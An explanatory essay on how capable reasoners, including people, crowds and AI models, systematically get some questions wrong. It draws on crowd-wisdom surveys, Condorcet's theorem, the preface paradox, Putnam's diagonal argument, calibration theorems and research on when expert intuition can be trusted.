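# Questions that intelligent reasoners tend to get wrong, and how to identify them in advance

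## What counts as a question that capable reasoners get systematically wrong

A misleading question is one that most respondents get wrong, usually by giving the same wrong answer. Psychologists also call it a deceptive or consensually wrong item. A well-known example is "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports that most of the 33 people asked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) answered yes. According to RetailWire, McCoy has said that only about a third of a crowd of MIT students got it right.

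These respondents were neither stupid nor careless. They probably remembered that Philadelphia is a large, historically important city and inferred that it must be the capital. The survey contained 50 statements of the form "X is the capital of Y", where X was always the most populous city in Y. The same inference gives the right answer for Columbia, South Carolina, and most respondents got that one right.

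A question that is merely hard produces a different pattern. People who know nothing relevant guess, and on a yes/no question about half of the guesses are right. In a pilot for another of their surveys, Prelec and colleagues found that 50% of respondents correctly judged the statement that the currency of Switzerland is the euro, which is what coin-flipping would produce. Only 30% were right about whether Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique, and 10% about whether Japan has the world's highest life expectancy. Ignorance alone cannot explain a score of 10%, since a coin would have done better. Something that the respondents knew, or thought they knew, was pushing them towards the wrong answer. (How often this happens is another matter: the researchers deliberately chose items so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them.)

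Here, a *reasoner* is any person, group (such as a crowd of students) or AI model that answers questions by thinking about them. A *blind spot* is a class of questions that a reasoner systematically gets wrong without being able to tell from its own reasoning.

### Systematic error and random error

A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction when the same or similar reasoners answer a question again, while a *random error* can fall on either side of the truth. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, call these bias and noise, and illustrate them with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight on their shared rifle is bent. Another team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye. An observer can predict roughly where the first team's next shot will land, but can say very little about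 the second team's.

For numerical estimates the two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Kahneman's summary, which Thought Economics quotes, is that total error equals bias squared plus noise squared. If *b* is the bias, σ the standard deviation of individual estimates, and *n* the number of independent estimates in an average, the expected squared error of that average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

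Suppose people place a city 5 degrees of latitude too far south on average, and their guesses scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. One guess has an expected squared error of 125, with 25 from the shared bias and 100 from the scatter. Averaging 25 guesses lowers the total to 25 + 4 = 29. Averaging ten thousand guesses brings it down to about 25, but more guesses can't bring it below 25 because averaging reduces only the scatter. The arithmetic is the same if one person, or one AI model, answers 25 times.

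### Confidence, cues and ways of checking

*Calibration* is how closely a reasoner's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated quiz player is right on 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence. *Resolution* is how well a reasoner's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A player who reports 95% confidence on the answers he gets right and 55% on those he gets wrong has high resolution.

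Both measures are poor on the Philadelphia question. Those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident, so giving more weight to confident votes did not reverse the majority. Respondents were also bound to be overconfident on average, because nobody who chooses between two answers should put less than 50% on the one chosen, and the survey's scale started at 50%. If only a third of them are right, their average confidence must exceed their accuracy by at least about 17 percentage points. The same overconfidence appears on any yes/no question that most people get wrong, even when those people are perfectly calibrated over a broad set of questions. A good calibration record therefore doesn't rule out large errors on a particular kind of question.

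A *cue* is a piece of information that a reasoner uses to infer an answer, such as a country's climate when judging how far north a city lies. *Feedback* is information from outside the reasoner about whether an answer was right. For example, a weather forecaster gets feedback the next day by looking out of the window.

An *answer key* is a trusted record of correct answers for scoring a reasoner. When Prelec and colleagues asked 25 dermatologists to judge from photographs whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, the answer key was the biopsy result for each lesion. A *verifier* is a procedure for checking whether a proposed answer is correct. For example, a software test can confirm that a program has sorted a list, even if the person running the test doesn't know how to write the program.

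### What a majority vote does to each kind of error

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem in 1785 that shows how much depends on whether individuals are more often right than wrong. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every outcome with more right votes than wrong ones:

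$$P(n,p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Number of voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Condorcet's theorem applies to the middle column. As a group grows, the probability of a correct majority rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half.

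Adding two voters to an existing group shows why. They can change the result only if one voter decided it, with everyone else tied. In that case, they turn a wrong result into a right one if the deciding voter was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They turn a right result into a wrong one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so adding the voters helps on balance. At *p* = 0.4 they are reversed, so adding the voters hurts.

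Prelec and colleagues found something close to the right-hand column when they asked art professionals to estimate the market prices of 20th-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. Each professional may have been reasoning sensibly. Expensive works are rare, and someone who does not recognise a piece does well to start from that *base rate*, meaning how often something is true across a whole class of cases. The vote then counted this same background fact once for every voter, which outweighed what a few of them knew about the particular work.

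Methods more refined than a simple vote can also fail when most of the crowd is misinformed, if they rely on common statistical models of voting. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models assume a participant is at least slightly more likely to pick the correct option than an incorrect one. People's predictions about other people's answers can sometimes expose the crowd's mistake.

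Condorcet's other premise, independence, rarely holds either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret ballots don't guarantee it. Voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same witness reports, learned the same concepts and sat in the same overheated room. Such common causes produce *correlated errors*, which different reasoners tend to make on the same questions and in the same direction. If one juror is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the next juror is more likely to be wrong too.

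One repair is to let *p* depend on the facts of the case. Facts are "truth-conducive" if they make each voter more likely right than wrong, and "misleading" if they do the opposite. Suppose that each voter is right with probability 0.7 in 80% of cases and with probability 0.3 in the other 20%. A single voter is then right 62% of the time. A very large group is right almost always in the first set of cases and almost never in the second, so its accuracy approaches 80%, and practically all its remaining errors are in the misleading cases. Usually, all anyone knows about a group is that its overall accuracy is above one half, which isn't enough to identify those cases.

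### Ability and accuracy

On most examination questions, stronger candidates give more right answers. On some questions, such as guessing the result of a fair coin toss, ability makes no difference. On others, ability makes answers worse. This can happen when a cue suggests the wrong answer, because abler people may notice the cue sooner or apply it more consistently.

The Philadelphia question shows how this could happen. A visitor who knows nothing about the United States has an even chance of guessing correctly. Someone who has learned that Philadelphia is the biggest city in Pennsylvania will probably say yes, and do worse than the visitor. Someone who has also learned that Harrisburg is the capital will answer correctly. Accuracy falls and then rises as knowledge grows, so a researcher who compares more and less knowledgeable people could find any of these relations, depending on whom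 she recruits.

A majority of capable people can get a question wrong even when greater ability helps, so a group's accuracy has to be measured separately from the effect of ability. In the art study, estimates rose reliably with the true price for 14 of the 20 professionals but only 5 of the 20 laypeople (graduate students with no training in art). Expertise clearly helped people tell cheap works from expensive ones. But both groups leaned towards low prices, and the professionals' majority judgment was still wrong for most of the expensive works.

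### What "wrong" presupposes

In an interview with UChicago News, Sunstein described bias as a systematic tendency in a specific direction "compared to the accurate value". A group can be wrong only if there is an accurate value, or at least some standard for a correct answer, whether or not its members agree. Many questions have a clear standard. For example, logic determines whether an argument is valid, and the state of the world in 2100 will determine whether a climate forecast for that year was right.

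An answer key is only a proxy for the truth. Even for physical measurement, the vocabulary published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) describes the true value of a quantity as unknowable in practice. A key can also depend on a choice. The answer to the statement about life expectancy in Japan depends on the year and on whether the ranking includes very small states, so the 90% might have been right under a different key. Anyone who finds a question that nearly everybody gets wrong should check the key before drawing conclusions about the respondents.

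In some areas, the standard for a correct answer is in dispute. Philosophers disagree about whether any facts make moral judgements correct and, if so, what kind of facts. Judgements of taste may express only what people like. With political choices, the problem is often just that nobody has specified the question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a presidential election, voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the correct answers can differ.

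In legal verdicts and forecasts, the best reading of the available evidence can still turn out false. A jury can reason well from strong evidence and still convict an innocent person. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking respondents what is more likely "given current evidence". Answers are then judged by what the evidence supports, so a later surprise does not by itself show that an answer was a mistake.

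### Why identification has to work on classes of question

Someone who knows that her answer to a yes/no question is wrong also knows the right answer, and will give that instead. The wrong answers that remain are therefore ones the reasoner believes are correct.

Observers without an answer key are not much better at detecting systematic error. Kahneman and colleagues ask their readers to picture the shooting targets from behind, where they can see the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye. They can still measure the scatter, but they can't tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place. Reports of confidence do not solve this problem. Prelec and colleagues constructed two yes/no questions on which ideally rational respondents would cast the same votes with the same confidence, although the correct answer to one is yes and to the other no.

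People can know in advance how often answers of a certain kind go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person may be right more often than not about guilt and innocence in general, but wrong more often than not in cases where a witness seems honest and is lying. That second class is useless for prediction, because anyone able to sort cases into it would already have seen through the witness. A useful class is defined by features that are visible before the answer is, such as "cases that rest on a single eyewitness" or "questions about whether a state's largest city is its capital". For the second of these, a person could look up some of the states and count how often the answer is yes. The count would not settle whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, since the same class includes Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, but it would give a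 reason to distrust the inference from size before anyone had looked up Pennsylvania.

The work starts with the limits on what any reasoner can discover about its own errors. The next step is to check five things about a question: whether experience has corrected reasoners in the past, which way familiar cues point, how abler reasoners perform, what agreement means, and which confident answers people later overturned. The work then covers tests of the reasoner on questions with known answers, and the harder case of questions in ethics, philosophy and AI alignment that have no answer key. The last step is to decide what to do with a question that looks suspect.

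## Why no reasoner can list all its own errors

Suppose a historian has written a book that makes 300 factual claims. She has checked every claim and is 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She should be about 95% sure that the book contains at least one mistake, and expect about three. But she can't say which claims are mistaken, because each one is, as far as she can tell, 99% likely to be true.

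Learning for certain that the book contains a mistake would barely help her find it. Her probability that any particular claim is false would rise from 1% to about 1.05% (0.01/0.951).

These numbers illustrate the preface paradox, which the philosopher D. C. Makinson published in 1965. His version needs no arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes an author who believes her book contains a mistake because other authors are fallible, she has found mistakes in her own earlier work, and her fact-checking is imperfect. The paradox appears if we accept that anyone who rationally believes *p* and rationally believes *q* also rationally believes "*p* and *q*". Applying this rule to her claims one at a time, we would have to conclude that she rationally believes the whole book is true, although she also rationally believes that something in it is false.

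Many philosophers give up the joining principle. Henry Kyburg, who had reached the same view in 1961 through a puzzle about lotteries, held that a rational person cannot believe a contradiction but can hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. Beliefs about logic make this position awkward. A student might have to pick 100 truths from a list that contains only logical truths and contradictions. She believes each of her picks, but also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, she believes a contradiction, because the list contains no other kind of falsehood. If none is wrong, her belief that she made a mistake denies a logical truth, so it is itself a contradiction. Perfect rationality therefore seems to rule out that belief, even though her past test scores may well support it.

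The 5% figure depends heavily on the claims being independent. Suppose instead that the historian took all 300 claims from one archive, which is 99% likely to be genuine and is otherwise a complete forgery. The expected number of false claims is still three, but now there is a 99% chance that the book contains no mistakes and a 1% chance that every claim is false. One confirmed mistake would show that the other 299 claims are false too. Systematic errors are more like the forged archive than like scattered slips, so a reasoner who finds one can learn where to look for more.

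### Truths that a reasoner cannot believe

The philosopher Roy Sorensen uses the word "blindspot" for a statement that is consistent, and may be true, but that a particular person cannot believe at a particular time. (This differs from a "blind spot" as defined earlier, which is a class of questions.) For example, Ben can believe the statement "Polar bears have black skin, but Ann does not believe it." Ann can't, because she would have to believe that polar bears have black skin, which would make the second half of the statement false.

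Every entry in a list of Ann's current errors has a form like "The capital is Harrisburg, but I believe it is Philadelphia." She cannot consistently believe any such entry, so she can't write out the list, though she can estimate its length. She can also believe a long statement that joins many entries with "or". The historian's preface amounts to such a statement, that she falsely believes her first claim, or falsely believes her second, and so on up to the last.

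Frederic Fitch published a related argument in 1963 that applies to everyone at once. If *p* is a truth that nobody knows, then "*p*, and nobody knows *p*" is also true. Nobody can know this second truth, because anyone who knew it would also know *p*, which would make the second truth false.

These limits apply only to a reasoner's list of its own current errors. Ben can list Ann's errors, and Ann can list the errors she made last year. If Ben shows her his list and she accepts it, she changes her mind, and the entries become past errors. Ann can't hold a belief and its correction at the same time, but Sorensen's argument doesn't imply that she can never learn the truth about polar bears.

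### Putnam's diagonal argument

None of this rules out a reasoner with no systematic errors to list. In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that rules this out for any reasoner that follows a computer program, provided the questions may involve any pattern a program can generate.

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define by a fixed formula how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the two conditions that Putnam wanted an ideal method to meet. The method should be computable, meaning that a program could carry it out given unlimited time and memory. It should also catch on eventually to every computable pattern, so that its probability for the correct next item rises above one half and stays there. Putnam proved that no method meets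 both conditions. For sequences of 0s and 1s (bits), the proof goes like this:

1. Take any computable predictor. Given the bits so far, it returns a probability that the next bit will be 1.
2. Before there are any bits, run it to get a first forecast. If the forecast is below one half, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
3. Feed that bit to the predictor, run it again, and apply the same rule to the new forecast. Continue without end.

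A program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and writing down the less likely bit at each step. The predictor never gives a probability above one half to the bit that comes next, so it never learns the pattern, even though the sequence is computable.

A simple frequency-based predictor illustrates the construction. If *r* of the first *n* bits were 1s, it assigns a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next bit being 1.

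| Position | 1s so far | Forecast that the next bit is 1 | Bit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 2/4 = 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 |

The sequence continues 010101…, and the forecasts keep switching between exactly one half and slightly less. (A forecast of one half is a tie, not strictly an error, but anyone who has to name a single bit needs a rule for ties, and an opponent who knows the rule can write the other bit.) A child would spot the alternating pattern within a few seconds, but the frequency rule never does because it uses only the number of 1s and ignores their order.

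A programmer could add a check for alternating bits, and the predictor would then predict 010101… correctly. But the improved predictor is also a program, so the same three steps produce a different sequence that defeats it. Each sequence in this argument is trivial for the program that generates it, so none of them defeats every predictor.

In response, Carnap wanted to consider only laws in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam had given the example of a law that makes exactly the prime-numbered positions red, and Carnap replied that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish it, and therefore that an adequate formula had to be able to do so too.

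Restricting the patterns makes learning easier. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a strategy called learning by enumeration, which lists the candidate patterns and always predicts with the first one that fits the data so far. If the true pattern is on the list, only finitely many false candidates come before it, and the data will eventually eliminate each of them. A program can carry out this strategy if a program can generate the list. But no program can list every computable sequence and nothing else, as a diagonal argument shows. Given any such list, a sequence that differs from the first entry at the first bit, from the second entry at the second bit, and so on, is computable but not on the list. So a program can be reliable over a limited range of patterns specified beforehand, but not over all computable patterns.

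Putnam favoured a method that relies on people to propose theories. It uses the earliest proposed theory that agrees with the data, and it will settle on the truth if anybody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg, following earlier critics, replies that if a program generates the proposals, the diagonal argument applies to the program and the method together. If the proposals come from some other source, Carnap's method could use that source too. In either case, a mechanical reasoner that has exhausted its own theories needs someone else to suggest the missing one.

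### The Solomonoff–Levin predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting sequences that appears to do what Putnam had just proved impossible. Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. The method combines a huge collection of predictors instead of choosing one. Each predictor has a starting weight, which goes up or down after every bit according to the probability the predictor gave to that bit. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts.

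Such a mixture never does much worse than its best member. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came. If one member of the mixture starts with weight *w*, the mixture gives any sequence at least *w* times the probability that this member gives it, so

$$\text{total penalty of the mixture} \le \text{total penalty of the member} + \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

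With a starting weight of 1/1000, the extra penalty is at most about 10, even over a billion bits. A mixture of all computable predictors would therefore do well on any sequence that some computable predictor does well on. But that mixture is not computable. If it were, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence that the mixture predicted badly, even though one of the predictors in it predicts that sequence perfectly.

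Solomonoff and Levin got around this by considering a larger collection of predictors. A computable predictor assigns a probability to every finite string of bits, and a program can calculate each probability to any desired precision. The larger collection also includes assignments that a program can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value but never show how far below it they are. A program *can* list all the assignments in this collection, and the mixture of them also belongs to it. This mixture seems to perform about as well as any possible method, including itself.

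Sterkenburg's objection is that a forecaster doesn't need the probability of a whole string. She needs the probability of the next bit given the bits so far, which is the probability of the longer string divided by that of the shorter one. When both numbers are creeping upwards, their ratio can go up or down. In Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a short proof confirms that a program cannot approach the next-bit probabilities of the Solomonoff–Levin predictor from below:

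- Suppose that a program could. Feed the predictor a run of 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passes one half. This must happen at some point, since the predictor eventually learns every computable pattern, including endless 1s.
- Write a 0, and then feed it 1s again until the estimate passes one half once more. Write another 0, and keep going.
- The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor is badly surprised by a 0 again and again, so it never settles on the right forecasts. That contradicts its ability to learn every computable pattern.

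A program can still produce guesses at the next-bit probability that eventually settle on the right value. But nobody can tell at any given moment whether the current guess is close, and a forecaster has to announce a probability before the next bit arrives. If a program decides when to stop and announce, the forecaster is using an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it. Admitting every predictor whose values a program can eventually settle on doesn't help either, because the diagonal argument also works within that larger collection and within each wider one Sterkenburg considers.

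The Solomonoff–Levin predictor still learns every computable pattern in principle, but no person or machine could run it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. His case looks strong, because rejecting it would mean calling something a method even though it can never be relied on to produce a forecast.

### Calibration cannot be guaranteed either

Calibration is a more modest aim than learning every pattern, and it seems a forecaster could monitor it herself.

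In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved a theorem about Bayesian forecasters, who begin with a probability for every possible course of events and update it as events unfold. Such a forecaster is *coherent* if her probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers daily forecasts of rain. Pick out a set of days by any rule that uses only information available before each day's weather. After *k* days, let *p*ₖ be the proportion of the selected days on which it rained, and let πₖ be the average forecast for those days. If the rule goes on selecting days for ever, a coherent forecaster must be certain that

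$$p_k-\pi_k \to 0$$

A forecaster considers each day's forecast her best estimate of what will happen, so she expects the gap between outcome and forecast to be zero on average, whatever has happened before. Over many days, she expects the gaps to cancel out.

Dawid saw this as a cause for concern, though it sounds reassuring. Suppose the forecaster gives a temperature each day that she considers equally likely to be too high or too low, and on 80 of the first 100 days the real temperature turns out higher. An onlooker would tell her to raise her estimates. By her own probabilities, however, the 100 days were like independent tosses of a fair coin, so she must attribute the result to chance, even though its probability was less than one in a billion. If she corrects for her past record, she departs from the probabilities she began with and is no longer coherent. (She could have begun with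 probabilities that allowed for a faulty method, but then her daily estimates would already reflect that possibility, and the theorem would apply to those estimates.) Dawid remarked that no realistic forecaster would believe so strongly in her own calibration.

Her certainty is justified if her starting assumptions include the process that actually produces the weather. The conflict between coherence and learning from one's record would also disappear if some set of starting probabilities stayed calibrated whatever the weather did. Dawid doubted that such a set existed, and in 1985 Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does. He imagined that the chance of rain depends on the forecast *x*, and is *x* + ½ when *x* is at most ½ and 1 − *x* when it is higher. No forecast then matches the chance of rain it produces. For example, a forecast of 30% makes the chance 80%,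 and a forecast of 70% makes it 30%.

An even simpler rule is that it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. This defeats every forecasting rule that gives a definite probability each day. Putnam's construction uses the same trick. In the table above, the frequency rule gives a 1 a probability of exactly 50% at every odd-numbered position, where the bit is always 0, and a little less than 50% at every even-numbered position, where the bit is always 1. A calibration chart that grouped all the forecasts near 50% would make the rule look well calibrated, since half the bits are 1s.

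In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Belot (2013) argues that such failures are the normal case. A forecaster passes his test if, in the long run, average forecasts match average outcomes both on days with forecasts of at least 50% and on days with lower forecasts. He describes a game in which two players take turns to extend a sequence by as many bits as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to pass, but the second can always prevent this. On each turn, she keeps writing whichever bit the forecaster considers less likely, until the average forecast and average outcome differ by at least 25 percentage points on one of the two kinds of day. She can do this whatever the first player has written. In topology, which Belot draws on, a set of sequences counts as negligibly small if the second player can always keep the resulting sequence outside it. The set of sequences on which any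 given forecaster passes the test is negligible in this sense, though a coherent forecaster is certain that the real sequence will belong to it.

But "typical" in topology doesn't mean "likely". If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which this happens form a topologically negligible set. Anyone who treated topologically negligible sets as improbable would have to be confident that the share of heads never settles at a fixed value. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues object along these lines in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. They call Belot's conditions self-defeating because they demand extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. *Pride and Probability*, another reply, identifies several natural classes of problem on which Bayesian learners typically succeed even by the topological standard, but they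 typically fail on some problems in sufficiently complex classes.

Belot's theorem is best understood as a result about interference. His second player sees every forecast and has unlimited chances to respond, which is enough to ruin any record of good calibration. The theorem gives no estimate of how often forecasters fail when the weather doesn't depend on their forecasts.

### What randomised forecasts achieve

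Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the sequence of events. A forecaster who can't randomise loses, but one who can is able to bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence Nature chooses.

In one simple method, the forecaster uses only whole percentages. She finds two neighbouring values in her record, say 40% and 41%, such that it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one. She chooses between them at random, with odds that depend on the sizes of the two past errors. Rain tends to reduce the error at 41%, and dry weather tends to reduce the error at 40%. An opponent who has to choose the weather before the draw can't make both errors worse on average.

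The forecaster has to keep the random draw secret. In the usual set-up, which Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except her randomisation. Belot points out that randomising would make no difference if the weather could respond to the number she actually announces.

The result also shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, because the method uses no meteorology. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the first forecaster's average penalty is 0 and the second's is 0.25. The second forecaster has no resolution,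 meaning that her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones, so she can't use her excellent calibration record to identify which days she is likely to get wrong.

### Questions whose answers depend on the reasoner

Putnam, Oakes and Belot all build the bad sequence from the predictor's own output. The answers to most questions don't depend on the reasoner's output. Harrisburg, for example, is the capital of Pennsylvania regardless of how the MIT students in the survey answered. The diagonal argument doesn't help determine whether a reasoner makes many systematic errors on such questions or none. The historian's reasoning does apply to them, but only if she has an error rate, which she can get only by checking some of her claims against the facts.

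The proofs matter more when the correct answer depends on what the reasoner says or believes. The medieval philosopher John Buridan found a minimal case: "You do not believe this sentence." The sentence is false if you believe it and true if you don't. Someone else who knows what you believe can easily work out whether it is true, but the same information doesn't help you, because changing your opinion changes the answer.

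Choices can also have this structure. Brian Skyrms gives an example in which a psychologist who predicts people's choices with 90% accuracy offers you a red box and a blue box. She has put $1 in the box she predicts you will choose and $10 in the other. If you are about to choose red, you should expect $1.90 from red and $9.10 from blue, so you have a reason to switch. As soon as you settle on blue, the figures reverse. More thought doesn't help, because she already took your thinking into account when she made her prediction.

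Everyday cases are usually less extreme. A forecast of heavy traffic may keep enough drivers at home that the roads are clear. A poker player who always bluffs in the same situation will lose to someone who notices the habit. An examiner who has read last year's answers can choose questions that last year's methods get wrong. People who search for an AI model's weak points can likewise choose questions that the model gets wrong, without the complete control that Putnam's proof assumes.

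A reasoner can often recognise such a question before anyone knows the answer by asking whether the correct answer depends on the reasoner's own answer, or whether someone chose the question after studying how the reasoner answers. If either is true, being clever and careful offers less protection than usual, because the opponent or the situation can adapt to whatever the reasoner concludes. It may be better to keep the answer private until the outcome is fixed, randomise where the stakes allow it, or consult someone whose opinion doesn't affect the result.

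## First check: has experience corrected wrong answers to such questions?

Most questions don't adapt to whoever answers them, so experience can correct a bad way of answering. A forecaster who overstates the chance of rain will see more dry days than she predicted, and she may learn to lower her estimates. The first check on a suspect question is whether experience has corrected wrong answers to questions like it. That depends on whether the subject is regular enough for anyone to learn the answers, and whether people find out soon and clearly when they are wrong.

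When both conditions hold, a systematic error could last only if it survived many corrections. If either fails, an error can last indefinitely, but people's answers aren't necessarily wrong, since an untested rule of thumb may happen to be right.

### Conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies firefighters and other professionals at work, mostly documented successes. They expected to disagree when they began writing a joint article, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have high *validity*, meaning that identifiable cues have stable relationships to later events or to the results of actions. The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn those relationships, through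 long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because they see many sick infants and learn fairly soon which ones are infected. Some of them could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the signs these nurses were using by questioning them about particular cases, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

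A stock trader may have just as much practice, but there is little in his environment to learn. If people could predict from public information that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

Confidence is a poor substitute for either condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each candidate. Having the correct answers on record therefore helps only if they change how people judge the next case.

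In some environments, cues are too weak for people to learn from experience but strong enough for a statistical formula to use. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical predictions. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in 65. One reason is that people often judge identical cases differently, while a formula doesn't. In another study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles, and a researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. When a class of questions looks too noisy for anyone to learn from experience, it is still worth checking whether someone has analysed the records.

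### Which professions learn from experience

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached very different conclusions about experts because they had studied experts doing different tasks. Researchers who studied decision-making had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had looked mainly at fields such as physics.

He found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Several features of their work separated the two groups:

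| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do poorly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes while they judge it |
| They judge objects | They judge human behaviour |
| Outcomes are fairly predictable | Outcomes are less predictable |
| The task repeats | Each case is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
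| The problem divides into parts | It doesn't |

These features tend to occur together, as they do for grain inspectors, who have nearly all the advantages, so the lists alone can't show how much each one matters. Weather forecasting is an exception. Forecasters predict rain well even though the atmosphere changes constantly, which suggests that predictability and feedback matter more than whether the thing judged stays the same. A field can also move from one side of the table to the other. Steelmakers, for example, worked largely by feel until they acquired thermometers and chemical tests.

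Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with rain than with hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. An AI model can be just as uneven. Developers can train it to program by running its code against tests, but they have no such test for its forecasts about 2050.

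The check must therefore apply to a class of questions, not a profession. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, likewise recommend analysing experts' performance on the specific tasks they face. Length of service can also mislead. According to *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, many accounting tasks are unlikely to provide enough of the right experience in ordinary work.

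### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the 20th century, a New York physician was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the usual symptoms appeared. He believed that the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his predictions, and he was always right. But he was spreading typhoid with his unwashed hands, so the prompt, unambiguous feedback he got strengthened his mistaken belief instead of correcting it.

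The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases she applies the lesson to. Its example is a manager who uses a test to choose employees.

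| How past cases relate to new ones | Hiring example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Some kinds of case are missing from the past | The manager has never hired anyone with a low score | Wicked |
| Some kinds of past case no longer arise | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | Wicked |
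| They overlap only partly, for a systematic reason | Everyone hired got special help, which improved their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the job | Wicked |

Predictions can be inaccurate even in a kind environment. If test scores are only loosely related to performance, the manager will make many mistakes, perhaps more than she would in a mildly wicked environment. But the errors are random, and as she sees more employees she can better judge how well the test predicts performance. In a wicked environment the mismatch is systematic, so seeing more cases may not help.

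People can also make an environment wicked by acting on what they have learned. Suppose a manager tries a new process, gets bad results in the first week and abandons it. If the results were due to bad luck, she will never find out. If good luck had instead led her to keep a poor process, later results might have exposed the mistake. Hogarth and colleagues call this the "hot stove" effect.

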